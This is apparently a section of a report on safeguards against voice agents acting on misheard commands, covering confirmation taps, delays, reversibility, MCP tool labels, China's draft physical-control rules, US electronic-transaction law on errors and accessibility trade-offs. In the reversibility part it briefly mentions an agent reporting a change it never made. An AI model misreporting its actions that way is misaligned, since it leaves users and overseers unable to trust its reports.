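A company could send the address its agent heard, such as "50 Oak Street", to the customer's phone and have the agent wait for a tap before acting. Unlike a spoken yes, a tap doesn't pass through the recogniser, so the agent can't mistake background conversation for approval. The Amazon Echo in Portland could not have sent its recording if the owner had needed to press a button first.

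A customer may still approve a wrong address on a screen out of habit, as with spoken confirmation. Many callers also can't look at one while driving, cooking, or holding the phone to their ear.

### Delaying the action

With a delay, the agent accepts the order, sends the customer a message with the address, and waits before passing anything to the driver. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 orders have the wrong address and the company holds every order for ten minutes. If 60% of the affected customers notice and cancel in time, eight orders still go to the wrong address. The 980 customers with correct orders don't have to do anything, whereas they would have to answer a question.

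A delay also solves the problem, described earlier, that interrupting an agent stops its speech but not its background work. During the ten minutes, the agent has not yet carried out the action, so nothing has to be recalled. The customer should be able to cancel by tapping, because a recogniser that misheard the address can also mishear "cancel".

However, with a delay, silence counts as consent, so a customer who doesn't see the message approves the wrong address without knowing it. Some actions also lose their value if they have to wait. For example, a smart lock that takes ten minutes to open is little use to someone waiting outside.

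### Making the action reversible

Some mistakes are easy to undo. A calendar can restore a deleted meeting, and a bank can unfreeze a card. A delivery company can redirect a parcel, but only before it arrives. Nobody can undo the disclosure once a contact has heard a private recording sent by mistake.

Xu and colleagues propose that after every action, an agent should observe the new state of the world, compare it with the intended state, repair or compensate for any difference, and tell the user what happened. This would catch an order that never went through or a change that the agent reported but never made, but not the misheard address. The agent has recorded delivery to number 50 as the intended state, so it would find a match and report success.

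So reversal usually depends on the user noticing the error. The checks in this section that rely on the agent's own record of the request have the same limit. They all miss a wrong value that is valid, plausible and permitted unless someone compares it with what the user wanted.

### What platforms provide

Amazon has long let Echo owners turn off voice purchasing or protect it with a spoken code. Turning it off blocks all voice purchases, including the intended ones. A code helps to establish that the buyer has permission, so it guards against orders triggered by children, guests and televisions. It doesn't guard against a misheard quantity, because an owner whose order for one bag of dog food is misheard as nine will still give the correct code.

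OpenAI's advice to get agreement before changing an account is guidance for developers, and the MCP specification is only slightly firmer. It states that applications "should" ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before calling the tool. In a technical standard, "should", unlike "must", allows exceptions. The stated reason for showing inputs is to prevent data leaks, but showing them would also reveal a wrong house number.

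MCP servers can label their tools so that an agent's software can identify which ones need care. The protocol defines four such labels, apart from a display name.

| Label | Meaning when true | Default | Accurate value for `create_delivery` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | False |
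| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | True |

By default, the agent's software should assume that a tool with no labels can do irreversible harm. But the second row shows a gap for tools that only add something. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, advises developers to mark such tools as non-destructive. A delivery order adds a record and deletes nothing, so a careful developer would set `destructiveHint` to false. An application that requires confirmation only for destructive actions would then send the parcel to number 50 without asking. For voice agents, `readOnlyHint` is the safer guide because it separates lookups from write actions.

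The labels are also only hints. A server can mislabel a tool, so the specification requires applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Many servers provide no labels, and applications differ in how strictly they follow the defaults. According to the blog post, large companies want more labels, while developers of autonomous agents think confirmations slow things down and prefer sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed environment. Sandboxing is a poor substitute here, because a parcel order only works if it reaches systems outside the sandbox.

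A fixed label can't reflect circumstances either. Turning off the headlights is harmless in a garage but dangerous on a motorway. A Model Context Protocol working group is considering labels that can change while the agent is running, which could let a car's software mark that command as risky only when the car is moving.

### China's rules on physical controls

China is the clearest case of a government requiring physical controls for functions that software can also operate. On 12 February 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft revision of GB 4094-2016, the national standard for vehicle controls and indicators. The aim was to reduce driver distraction and reliance on touchscreens, according to GoAuto's *China to mandate physical buttons* (2026). By Caixin's dates, the draft came out 13 days before the Lynk & Co crash, so it could not have been a response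 to the crash, although Internet Info Agency (2026) presents the rules on physical controls as one.

The draft would require dedicated controls for functions such as gear selection, wipers, defoggers and emergency calls. Carz's *China plans to mandate physical controls in cars, bans yoke steering wheel* (2026) adds that drivers must be able to use these controls without looking, and that basic functions must keep working after a software crash or a loss of power. For lighting, Carz mentions turn signals and hazard lights but not headlights. Its list isn't complete, so the draft may also cover headlights.

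The standard had apparently not been finalized by late October. SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* gives a comment deadline of 13 April. In August, Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) still described it as a draft covering 19 functions. On 21 October, the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* (人民日报海外版) reviewed the year's new vehicle rules in *工信部等四部门印发新规征求意见稿* (2026) and did not include this one.

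A second draft, which four agencies published on 10 October, deals with lights directly. Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026) reports that the comment period ran until 10 November. Carmakers that use virtual controls for lighting, wipers or defrosting would also have to fit physical ones. Applications to approve new models would have to meet the requirements from 1 January 2027, and makers of approved models would have until 1 July to file extra evidence. Makers who miss that deadline would have to stop production and recall the cars if a safety hazard remains, according to a report by China's state radio, *四部门就汽车设计测试等征求意见 哪些热点问题有了新解答* (王, 2026). The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers supports the draft, according to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026).

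As these reports describe them, neither draft would have prevented the Lynk & Co error. 钛媒体's *多部门拟规范汽车采用虚拟操纵件替代传统物理按键的产品*, a detailed Chinese news summary of the October clause, gives touch-sensitive and pressure-sensitive keys as examples of virtual controls and does not mention voice. Even if regulators decide that voice counts, the clause requires a physical control as well as the virtual one. A driver could then turn the headlights back on by hand when the voice system refuses, but a misheard command could still turn them off. Preventing that takes an interlock, and the reports mention no such requirement.

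### Who is bound by a misheard order

When these safeguards fail, someone has to pay for the wrong delivery. In the United States, the most relevant law is section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act. Arizona's version of the section is *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

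Section 10 lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts automatically. The agent must have given the person no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On discovering it, the person must also:

- promptly tell the other party about the error and that the order was unintended
- take reasonable steps to return or destroy anything received, following the other party's reasonable instructions
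- not have used or benefited from what arrived.

A company can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. But companies have a reason to offer a confirmation step, because a customer who had a chance to correct the order can no longer rely on the right.

The section protects against "an error made by the individual", but a customer who said "fifteen" and was misheard made no error. According to the drafters' official comment, this right does not apply if the electronic agent causes the error.

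| What happened | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The customer says "fifty" by mistake, and the shop's agent never checks | The customer can cancel under section 10 |
| The customer says "fifty" by mistake, then approves a read-back | The customer had a chance to correct it, so the general law of mistake applies |
| The customer says "fifteen", and the shop's agent records "fifty" | The agent made the error, so an agreed checking procedure or the general law of mistake decides |
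| The customer says "fifteen" to a personal assistant, which orders "fifty" from a shop | The order probably counts as the customer's own, subject to the general law of mistake |

The "agreed checking procedure" in the third row comes from another part of section 10. If both sides have agreed on a method for detecting errors and only one follows it, the side that followed it can cancel an order containing an error the method would have revealed. A promised read-back might count as such a method. If the shop's agent skipped it, the customer would have a fairly good argument for cancelling, although no court decision cited here tests that argument.

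Oddly, the Act gives a clearer right to someone who misspoke than to someone the agent misheard. In practice the misheard customer may still have the stronger case, because she never asked for a delivery to number 50 and can argue that she never agreed to one. The call recording would be the best evidence, and the shop usually has it.

The fourth row is the most worrying for users of personal agents. The drafters' comments treat an order issued by a person's own computer as that person's act. The shop received a clear order for number 50 and had no way to know that the user had said "fifteen". The user may therefore have to rely on the shop's returns policy or a claim against the assistant's maker.

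Several other countries have similar rules with the same gap. Tanzania's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2015) goes further than the American law in one respect, by requiring an automated system to offer a chance to correct input errors. If the system doesn't, the person may withdraw the message. Under Ghana's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2008), a contract isn't valid if the person made a material error and had no easy opportunity to correct it. Zambia's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2009) treats such an agreement as never formed. All three laws cover errors that the person made, and their drafters were probably thinking of someone typing 1,000 instead of 100. A voice agent can introduce the error itself, and the laws don't clearly cover that.

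### What the limits cost

Every limit blocks some requests that the user meant. A cap on voice payments can block a rent payment, and restricting deliveries to saved addresses prevents a user from sending a present to a new friend. If a voice agent sends users to a screen for anything important, many will reasonably wonder why they didn't use the screen from the start.

In cars the trade-off is harder to judge, because speaking lets drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Internet Info Agency cites simulated tests by the safety body Euro NCAP in which drivers took 1.2 seconds to turn on hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen, but those tests don't show how either compares with voice. Still, Lynk & Co's interlock inconveniences drivers very little, since hardly anyone needs to turn off the headlights by voice while moving.

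These limits do the most harm to people who can't easily use anything but voice. A blind customer may not be able to read an address on a phone without a screen reader, and someone with severe cerebral palsy may be unable to press a button at all. If a bank requires a tap for every payment, a customer who can't tap has to ask someone else to do it, and loses independence and privacy. But removing the requirement would put the same customer at serious risk of unintended payments, because commercial recognisers got more than half the words wrong for speakers with severe dysarthria.

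Safeguards that need no hands or eyes, such as spending caps, checks against past payees, and interlocks, are the best place to start. A delay can also work if the person can cancel through a device they already use, such as a head switch or an eye tracker, or can name a relative to receive the message. Rules that require physical controls do not disadvantage disabled users as long as voice control remains available, but replacing voice can take away the only control they have. The Chinese drafts appear to require physical controls alongside voice for most functions. A company that requires a tap for every purchase rules out approval by voice, and should at least offer another way to approve.
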